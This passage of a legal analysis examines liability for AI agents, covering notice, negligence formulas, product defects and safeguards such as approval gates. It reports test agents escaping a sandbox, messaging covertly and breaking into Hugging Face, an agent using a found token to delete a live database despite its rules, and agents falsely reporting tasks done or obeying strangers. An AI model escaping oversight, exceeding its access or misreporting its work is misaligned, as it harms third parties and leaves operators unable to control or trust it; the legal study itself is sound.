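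A defendant who consciously disregarded a danger may owe punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the claimant. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford knew from crash tests that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. An AI developer's own test results can therefore be some of the most damaging evidence against it.

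California now requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. To win them against a company, a plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it, or knowingly disregarded the danger posed by an employee. A warning that reached only lower-level staff may therefore be enough to make a company liable for compensation but not for punitive damages.

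Knowledge matters even more in the old law on dangerous animals. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit a woman, and an English court held that people who keep an animal they know has a habit of attacking are liable for the injury without any proof of carelessness. American courts adopted the same rule for dogs. An owner whose dog lunges at the postman has notice even if the dog has never bitten anyone, so the rule's nickname, "one free bite", is misleading. The known tendency must also match the harm, so knowing that a dog chases cats does not make its owner strictly liable when it bites a child. Many states have since passed statutes that make owners liable even for the first bite.

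An agent that has twice exceeded its spending limit is a little like a dog that has lunged twice. An owner who knows a dog is dangerous can be strictly liable for the harm it does, but courts would have to extend that rule before it covered software. Until they do, an operator's knowledge of an agent's tendencies is evidence of negligence. Unlike dogs, copies of an agent run on the same model, so one customer's bad experience is a warning about every other copy. A developer can also retrain the model overnight, which may remove the tendency or add a new one.

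### How much one signal should change the estimate

People who receive a signal have to judge how likely harm has become. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in any given week. Complaints from outsiders arrive in 50% of the weeks that end in harm and in 2% of the harmless ones. The agent also has an automatic alert, which sounds in 90% of harmful weeks and 30% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they show why signals differ so much in value. Over 10,000 weeks, about 100 would end in harm:

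| | Outside complaint | Automatic alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful weeks with the signal (out of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Harmless weeks with the signal (out of 9,900) | 198 | 2,970 |
| Chance of harm once the signal arrives | 50 in 248, or about 20% | 90 in 3,060, or about 3% |

The alert catches more of the harmful weeks than the complaint does, but it is much weaker evidence because it sounds so often when nothing is wrong. The strength of each sign depends on the ratio between its rate in harmful weeks and its rate in harmless ones. The complaint is 25 times as common in harmful weeks, and the alert only three times. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 25 gives 25 to 99, which is the same 20%.

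If both signals arrive in one week, and neither makes the other more likely, the ratios multiply and the chance of harm rises to about 43%. But when one employee reads the complaints and another watches the alerts, neither has reason to believe the chance is that high. A week without complaints reduces the chance of harm only from 1% to about 0.5%, because half of the harmful weeks bring no complaint.

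The estimate matters legally because of a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose the harm would cost $100,000, and pausing the agent would cost $5,000 and certainly prevent the harm. The expected loss is $1,000 with no signal and about $2,900 after the alert, so in both cases the operator may reasonably carry on. After the complaint, the expected loss is about $20,000, so carrying on is careless.

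The size of the possible loss matters as much as the strength of the signal. If the harm would cost $300,000, the alert alone would justify a pause, since 3% of that is $9,000. A response short of a pause can also be enough. Reading the agent's log might take half an hour, so it is worth doing after either signal, and an operator who reads the log after a weak alert has not ignored it.

### Hindsight bias and alert fatigue

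Jurors hear about a warning after they know the outcome, which makes the warning look clearer than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with a scenario about a city deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. Only 24% of participants who were not told of a flood thought one likely enough to justify the expense, while 57% of those told that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not having paid. Instructions meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

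Evidence about other alerts may help counter hindsight bias if warnings about the bias do not help much. A court should ask how many similar alerts the defendant received in the previous months and how many came to nothing. An alert that looks damning when shown alone may look less so in a list of 300 that staff investigated and closed.

People stop paying attention to alerts after many false alarms. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of its safety alerts. Many of these overrides were medically sound. The alert in the example above would sound about 31 times for every harmful week, and an employee who checked the first 30 and found nothing might well skim the next.

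Alert fatigue is a better excuse for the employee who didn't act on a warning than for the company. Someone decided how sensitive the alert should be and how many people would respond to it, and could have improved both decisions long before the harm. An operator can also blame the developer if the alert came with the product and had no useful settings.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, set the agents their tasks and supervised the tests, so it was both developer and operator, and a court would have no liability to divide between the two roles. The case is still useful because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a detailed account of the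 warnings as well as the break-in.

The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Testing of that model started on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

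Trouble began almost at once. On 8 May an agent faced a task that it could not complete without the internet, and it tried and failed to get access. By 13 May agents were leaving one another notes in an internal store of software packages, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. On 26 May some agents reached the internet. Four signals then reached people at OpenAI:

| Date | Who received the signal | What it indicated | What OpenAI did |
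|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet when they should not have | Testing continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Agents in a hacking test were using the software store to communicate and to move through the network | Responders advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after the software store had crashed | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
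| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Agents were interfering with OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked them to the attack on Hugging Face |

Agents got back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart, through a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it.

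California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials its staff had found. The two companies then compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. On either account, the attack had already been over for about a week.

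### Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different accusations, because a company that misses a sign it should have seen is negligent, while one that sees and understands the sign but carries on may be reckless. Yao's word "disregarded" fits recklessness better.

The late May signal was the clearest warning of danger to outsiders, because agents had reached the internet from an environment designed to keep them off it. OpenAI later found that agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face itself that day, though it has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack. A court would need to know how much of this the internal team saw and whom it told.

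The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it first looks, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so signs of it resemble the alert that sounds in 30% of harmless weeks. But the responders had more than an alert. They had established that agents were moving through OpenAI's network using a store meant for downloading software. These were also capable hacking agents with safeguards turned off, so the possible loss was large, and under Hand's formula that makes even a weak signal worth acting on. If the responders had also known about the internet access in May, they might have decided differently. In a negligence claim, a court can usually combine what different employees knew, but many courts refuse to do this when the claim requires a guilty state of mind.

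By 5 July, the warning was no longer ambiguous. OpenAI responded quickly and told the software's maker about the flaw. Its best argument is that the agents later got out through a different flaw, which nobody could have fixed because nobody knew of it. But the agents had just found one unknown flaw and might be expected to find another, and fixing the first would not stop them from looking. On OpenAI's own account, the restart on 7 July is therefore harder to justify than the decision of 27 June, and keeping the tests closed for longer would probably have prevented the attack.

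OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but attributes this view to hindsight. This is not an admission of negligence, because reasonable care does not require a company to do everything it could have done. OpenAI also writes that leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. This might protect the company from punitive damages, but it would not help much against a claim of ordinary negligence.

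OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which helps a claimant show that a timely warning was possible. It had used such monitoring before the incident, mainly on agents that its staff used for coding. Courts normally refuse to treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage defendants from making improvements, but they may admit evidence of it if the defendant disputes that the precaution was feasible.

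OpenAI's investigation also found a warning sign relevant to its role as developer. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when the tools they needed were missing or broken, and that OpenAI's training system sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI identified this afterwards, so it does not prove that anyone knew before July. A claimant would have to argue, as in the banana peel case, that the evidence had been there long enough for a careful developer to find it.

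OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June until a court orders the company to produce its internal messages.

### The suits by LASST and California

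Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST alleges roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. LASST relies on a California statute that prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to access it. It brings the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful business practices.

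LASST's case depends on its allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as OpenAI knowing that hundreds of agents were running amok. But OpenAI could have known in June that agents were misusing an internal tool without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's computers in July. Under the *Global-Tech* test, willful blindness would require somebody at OpenAI to have thought this intrusion highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove that a person had the necessary knowledge.

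LASST also points to what the agents wrote while they worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and that none tried to notify a human. A court that regards the software as a tool would not treat the agents' words as OpenAI's own knowledge, but they matter as a missed warning because a person or a monitoring program could have read them during the attack.

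The group must also show that the incident injured it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as an injury, as long as the work served the organisation's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that the group had sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

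California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. The lawsuit claims that this conduct was both unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

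Notice could matter to the nuisance claim too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. The comparison is loose because OpenAI did not promote escaping agents, but its lawyers may argue for the same requirement.

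California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap between the figures bears mainly on whether OpenAI misled the public. An incident could serve as a warning only once OpenAI had discovered it, so an escape in June that staff discovered in September could not have influenced a decision in July. Some of the incidents may also have been trivial.

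OpenAI replied in a statement to CNBC that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It pointed to its technical report, the independent review it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified. Other laboratories have reported similar incidents. That may show that the problem is difficult, but it also makes the danger more foreseeable for anyone who runs such tests after hearing about those incidents.

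Neither suit is for tort damages. LASST wants an injunction, and California wants an injunction, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A ruling in either case could therefore clarify what OpenAI knew without dividing a loss between developer and operator.

Florida's earlier suit, filed in June, concerns ChatGPT rather than test agents, but it also depends on notice. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (AP, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Because Altman is being sued personally, his own knowledge will matter as well as his staff's.

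### Warnings that arrive after the harm

A complaint can make the defendant responsible for damage that follows it, but it cannot prove that the defendant should have prevented the harm that came before. Suppose an agent publishes a false accusation at 9 a.m., the victim complains at noon, and the operator leaves the post up until evening. If the operator had been careful until noon, the victim may have no claim for the readers who saw the post before then, but has a strong one for those who saw it afterwards. The Rathbun operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, would have trouble defending the period after a complaint, whatever a court decided about the period before it.

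OpenAI's record is better here. It stopped the tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public the day after that. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT was answering questions rather than acting as an agent, but Schwartz's position was much like that of an operator who publishes a machine's work without reading it.

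On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. This was a very strong warning because it went to the people responsible and identified the problem exactly, and they could have checked it in minutes on any legal database. In April, Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. On 25 April, nearly six weeks after the warning, LoDuca and Schwartz filed what they presented as the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

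Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help was not inherently improper, and that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief.

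## Judging the developer's design

A developer can be liable for a badly designed agent even if it never received a warning. In the second half of Yao's test, the sign of a bad design is that the agent could do serious harm with no permission scope, review gate or grounding check to stop it. Yao treats this mainly as a matter of product liability, where a claimant has to prove that the agent is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

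### Is an AI agent a product?

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, a product is normally a physical object distributed commercially, though courts may include other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it treated charts for pilots differently, comparing them to a compass. An AI agent resembles the book when it writes and the compass when people use it to carry out a task.

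The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her allegation that Character Technologies designed the app to manipulate users with characters that passed for real people. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On Garcia's account, the design defects made possible the conversations that may have done the harm.

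Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects this reasoning with the litigation over social media addiction, in which companies had also argued that they supplied services, not products. But Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the filings contain no admission of liability. The ruling can therefore help a claimant get past a motion to dismiss, but it does not establish whether the app was defective.

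Conway's distinction helps someone in Shambaugh's position up to a point, because a complaint that OpenClaw let an agent publish something cruel without anyone checking it is about how the software works, while a complaint that a model wrote it is about expression. But product liability is poorly suited to reputational harm, so Shambaugh would probably do better to sue for negligent design. The evidence would be much the same, because in either claim the court would ask whether a sensible maker would have included the missing safeguard.

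### Proving that the design was defective

In many states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design. Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. "More human oversight" is too vague to qualify. A claimant should specify which actions the agent must hold for review, what the operator sees and what happens if nobody responds. For example, the agent could hold any post about a named person until the operator opens it, and delete the draft if it is still unopened after a week.

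Other states make the claimant's task easier. Florida's Supreme Court refused to require an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), so a claimant there can argue that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is hard to apply to AI agents, since few people have settled expectations about them. California also lets claimants rely on consumer expectations, but under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) they can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This second test suits AI cases because the developer usually knows what a safeguard would have cost.

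Poor warnings can be a defect too, but a good warning does not always excuse a bad design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a label telling him not to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the maker, because a safer tyre was available and a maker should expect some people to miss or forget a warning. By the same reasoning, a developer that could cheaply have fitted a gate should not be able to rely on a warning in the setup guide.

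Causation is harder to prove, particularly in the Rathbun case. If the operator would have approved the attack without reading it, the missing approval gate made no difference. Shambaugh would have a stronger case if he proposed a design that did not depend on the operator's attention. For example, OpenClaw could have blocked posts about named people unless the operator had specifically allowed them, or made the agent find a source for each factual claim. Causation is much easier to prove in Heyneman's case, because he told the Davos organisers he could not pay and so would almost certainly have rejected the sponsorship if the agent had shown it to him.

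Yao does not define when a developer's liability becomes "primary". On ordinary principles, the developer should bear most of the loss when a cheap safeguard would have prevented the harm whatever the operator did, and the operator had no good reason to know it was missing. This argument is weaker if the operator removed the safeguard or would have clicked through it.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

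Yao sets out what a careful developer would build in a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard. Despite its name, it measures the developer's design and not the agent's behaviour. It has four requirements:

1. **Gates before high-risk acts.** The agent must get the user's confirmation before any high-risk act, which here includes committing significant money. Spending caps and previews serve the same purpose.
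2. **Visible uncertainty.** When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface must show its sources, how confident the system is and where its training data are thin.
3. **Grounding.** The agent must have some form of check while it runs, such as a limit on tool calls, a second system to evaluate its work, or permissions that expire unless the user renews them.
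4. **Tamper-evident logs.** Whoever controls the recording must preserve the interaction log, including approvals and grounding checks.

Yao applies the second requirement to the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. If a legal research tool presented generated citations as real authorities it had retrieved, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the tool labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to check a database, the lawyers would be mainly to blame. Yao compares this with the rule for prescription drugs. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor generally need not also warn the patient. A developer could rely on lawyers in the same way if it gives them what they need to check the work. Yao accepts that displays of uncertainty may overload people instead of helping them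 judge how far to trust the system.

An advantage of this standard is that a court can apply much of it by inspecting the code and user interface, without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. But a feature can be present and still be useless. A developer might technically meet the first requirement with a prompt that appears 40 times a day and reads "Allow this action?" A court would also need to know what information the prompt displayed and how often users caught mistakes.

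Some 2026 products already have parts of the standard. According to Yao, Anthropic's Claude Code can require approval before it edits files, runs commands and tests, or makes network requests. Users can also add "hooks", small programs that run before a tool call and allow it, deny it or ask the user. Since August, a classifier has made many of these decisions by default. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a sandbox, controls network access and requires approval for operations that need wider powers.

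*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent on someone's own computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on it. OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, a feature called a heartbeat. For an agent that keeps running like this, Yao wants gates combined with grounding and logs.

Claude Code and Codex would help a claimant suing a less cautious developer, because they show that requiring user approval is practical in products people want to use. But Yao points out that these tools request approval based on technical risk, treating folder deletion as dangerous and posting a comment as routine. The Rathbun agent worked through GitHub's ordinary command-line tool, so a user who had approved that tool for submitting code might also have allowed the agent to post the accusation. Yao wants approval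 to be required when an act becomes legally significant, such as when an agent publishes a factual claim about someone.

### What a gate costs and what it saves

Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer should add a gate if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent publishes 200 posts a year and its operator takes 30 seconds to read each one. That is 100 minutes a year, or about $83 if the operator's time is worth $50 an hour. Suppose also that without a gate there is a 1-in-500 chance each year of a libel that does $100,000 of harm. The expected loss is then $200 a year.

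| Design | Yearly cost | Saving if readers stop 60% of the harm | Saving if they stop 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 posts | $83 | $120 | $40 |
| Review only the 20 posts that name a person | $8 | $120 | $40 |

Reviewing every post is worthwhile at the higher rate but not at the lower one, and the break-even rate is about 42%. Reviewing only the posts that name someone is worthwhile at either rate, assuming that all the harmful posts are among those 20 and the software can find them. In practice, the software would miss some. But even if readers stopped only 20% of the harm in the posts they saw, this narrower review would be worthwhile as long as the software flagged a little over a fifth of the harmful posts.

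The result also depends on the original risk. At 1 in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $20, so reviewing every post is never worth $83. The narrow gate then saves $12 if readers stop 60% of the harm and $4 if they stop 20%, so it is worth its cost only in the first case. A developer would also have to count the cost of building the gate, but this is small per person if many people use the software. For example, $200,000 spread over 100,000 operators is $2 each.

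The operator pays most of the gate's running cost, but the libel harms a stranger. An operator thinking only of their own convenience would leave the gate off and save the $83, which is a good reason for the developer to turn it on by default.

### Do people catch mistakes at a gate?

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code could mean that users were careless, or that 97% of the actions were harmless and users were right to approve them. To find out whether people notice harmful actions, researchers have to plant some.

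Dratsch and colleagues did this with breast scans in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they said was an AI system, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 45%. If people approving an agent's posts did no better, the gate on all 200 posts would be a waste of money with beginners as reviewers and barely worthwhile with experts. An unprovoked attack on a named person is easier to spot than a misread scan, but operators are likely to look less carefully than radiologists who know they are in a study.

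People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which people installing phone apps saw warnings about risky permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions at installation.

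Better design can make users much more likely to heed a warning, though. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of its warnings about insecure connections, whereas Firefox users clicked through 33%. Design may not explain the whole gap, because the two browsers' users may also have differed. Firefox users clicked through fewer than 10% of its malware and phishing warnings. People evidently heed some warnings, which weakens a developer's argument that gates never work.

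An approval gate also fails if the agent misdescribes what it is asking for. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, documents 11 cases of failure from two weeks in which 20 AI researchers probed six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. An approval screen should therefore show the actual command, recipient and text, not just the agent's summary.

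The agents also obeyed people who were not their owners, and could be fooled by people impersonating their owners. A review gate fails if a stranger can approve the action, so it has to verify who is approving it. One of the 11 cases involved libel that spread among agents, which makes it harder for a framework maker to describe the Rathbun attack as a freak event.

*Agents of Chaos* gives a court examples of what can go wrong but no estimate of how often. The participants were trying to break the agents. Shapira and colleagues chose to give the agents unrestricted access to the command line and tools, and did not compare them with agents that had gates. They also recorded some failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing. To their surprise, the agents rarely used OpenClaw's scheduling features to pursue goals on their own. Even an agent told to act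 autonomously tended to ask for detailed instructions.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted a company's live database after several safeguards controlled by different firms failed. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and it kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

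The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. In an unrelated file, it found a token, which works as a password for programs. It used the token to delete a volume, or unit of storage, on Railway that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were.

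Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests:

| Weak point | Who controlled it | Crane's complaint | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway designed it; PocketOS created and stored it | He made it to manage web domains, and nothing warned him that it could delete databases | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
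| No confirmation | Railway | A single request deleted the data at once | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion; Railway has now extended this to requests from programs |
| The backups | Railway; PocketOS could also keep its own | They sat in the same volume as the data | Railway also kept offsite backups, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disputes this, but they may be talking about different things. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists work only in a particular place, such as a single project. He does not say that they limit what a token can do there, so a token for the live project might still have been able to delete its database.

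The missing confirmation is the strongest point against Railway. Railway already gave people using its dashboard 48 hours to change their minds about a deletion, so the alternative design existed in its own product. On 13 April, in *Postgres volume lost*, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that such requests bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the loss was permanent. If that exchange took place before PocketOS lost its data on 24 April, it was a warning sign. It also suggests that people, as well as agents, could lose data through this weakness.

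Railway can reply that the request carried a valid token and that its documentation warned of permanent deletion. In a statement to ABC News, its chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS had left that token where the agent could find it, and its own most recent usable backup was three months old. A court could reasonably find both companies at fault.

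Cursor's position is harder to judge. According to Crane, its documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging live systems, and both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. That explanation deserves as little weight as the Rathbun agent's, but the rules plainly did not stop the deletion. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

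The loss was smaller than it first looked. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane speaking, according to Leib. The Deep Dive reports a lasting three-month gap, but Railway says PocketOS has all its data back. The remaining loss is mainly a weekend of disruption and the work of rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Many courts leave such purely financial losses to contract law. A rental business could seek compensation under its contract with PocketOS but would struggle to bring a tort claim against Railway or Cursor.

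The incident also shows a gap in the wording of Yao's test. Railway built neither the agent nor the model, so "developer" does not describe it well, yet it controlled the cheapest and most reliable safeguard. Yao's analysis of the Davos sponsorship includes the "tool provider" among those who may be liable, and the test would work better if it always included tool providers.

### The developer's best answers

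**Operators can switch the controls off.** In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable for an injury that resulted from a hole a factory had cut in the machine's safety gate. But the result can change if the maker designed the safeguard to come off. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. An "off" switch for approvals looks more like the removable guard than the hole, because the developer designed it.

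A maker may still leave a safety feature optional for a buyer who understands the choice. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a driver in a bus yard was injured by a reversing school bus whose owner had declined an optional reversing alarm. The court held that the maker was not liable, because the buyer knew the product well, the bus was reasonably safe without the alarm in some normal uses, and the buyer was better placed to weigh the risks. A software company that turns off Claude Code's permission prompts inside an isolated test machine is in a similar position to that buyer. A hobbyist running a public blog may not be, especially if the framework never offered an approval step before publishing. If an operator knowingly waives review, that should count against the operator, but the developer has to show that a meaningful safeguard was available.

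Courts do not require a maker to foresee the exact accident, so a developer may be liable even though nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court held that it was enough for the maker to foresee that its flammable cologne might come near a flame. The maker of a framework whose agents can publish online can likewise foresee that one will publish something false about a person.

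The argument is more convincing when a model developer makes it. The same paragraph of abuse might be dialogue for a villain in a novel or a post about a real programmer, and the developer may not know whether a person will review it before it is published. The developer can train the model to avoid unprovoked attacks on real people, but it cannot add an approval step to another company's software. A court should therefore judge each company by the safeguards within its control.

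A company that supplies a component is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else makes with it. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, and when the implants broke down inside patients, federal courts refused to hold DuPont liable. Under the 1998 Restatement, a supplier loses this protection if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product in a way that made that product defective.

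The second limit came up in *Garcia*, where Conway allowed a product claim against Google to proceed on allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reads her rulings as a sign that existing law can deal with AI without new doctrines. The settlement left Google's actual role undecided. A provider that only sold the Rathbun operator access to a model would have a much better defence, since the operator connected the models to OpenClaw and switched between them. Shambaugh would need to argue that the model itself was defective, perhaps because it was unusually prone to attacking real people. He would also have to prove which model wrote the post.

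Strict product liability probably does not reach a volunteer who posts free code, because the volunteer sells nothing, but it may reach a company. The 1998 Restatement covers those who give products away to promote "some other commercial activity", which could include a firm that offers free software to attract customers for paid hosting. A business that charges clients to install OpenClaw could not defend itself by pointing out that the original author gave the code away. European product law has its own exemption for free software.

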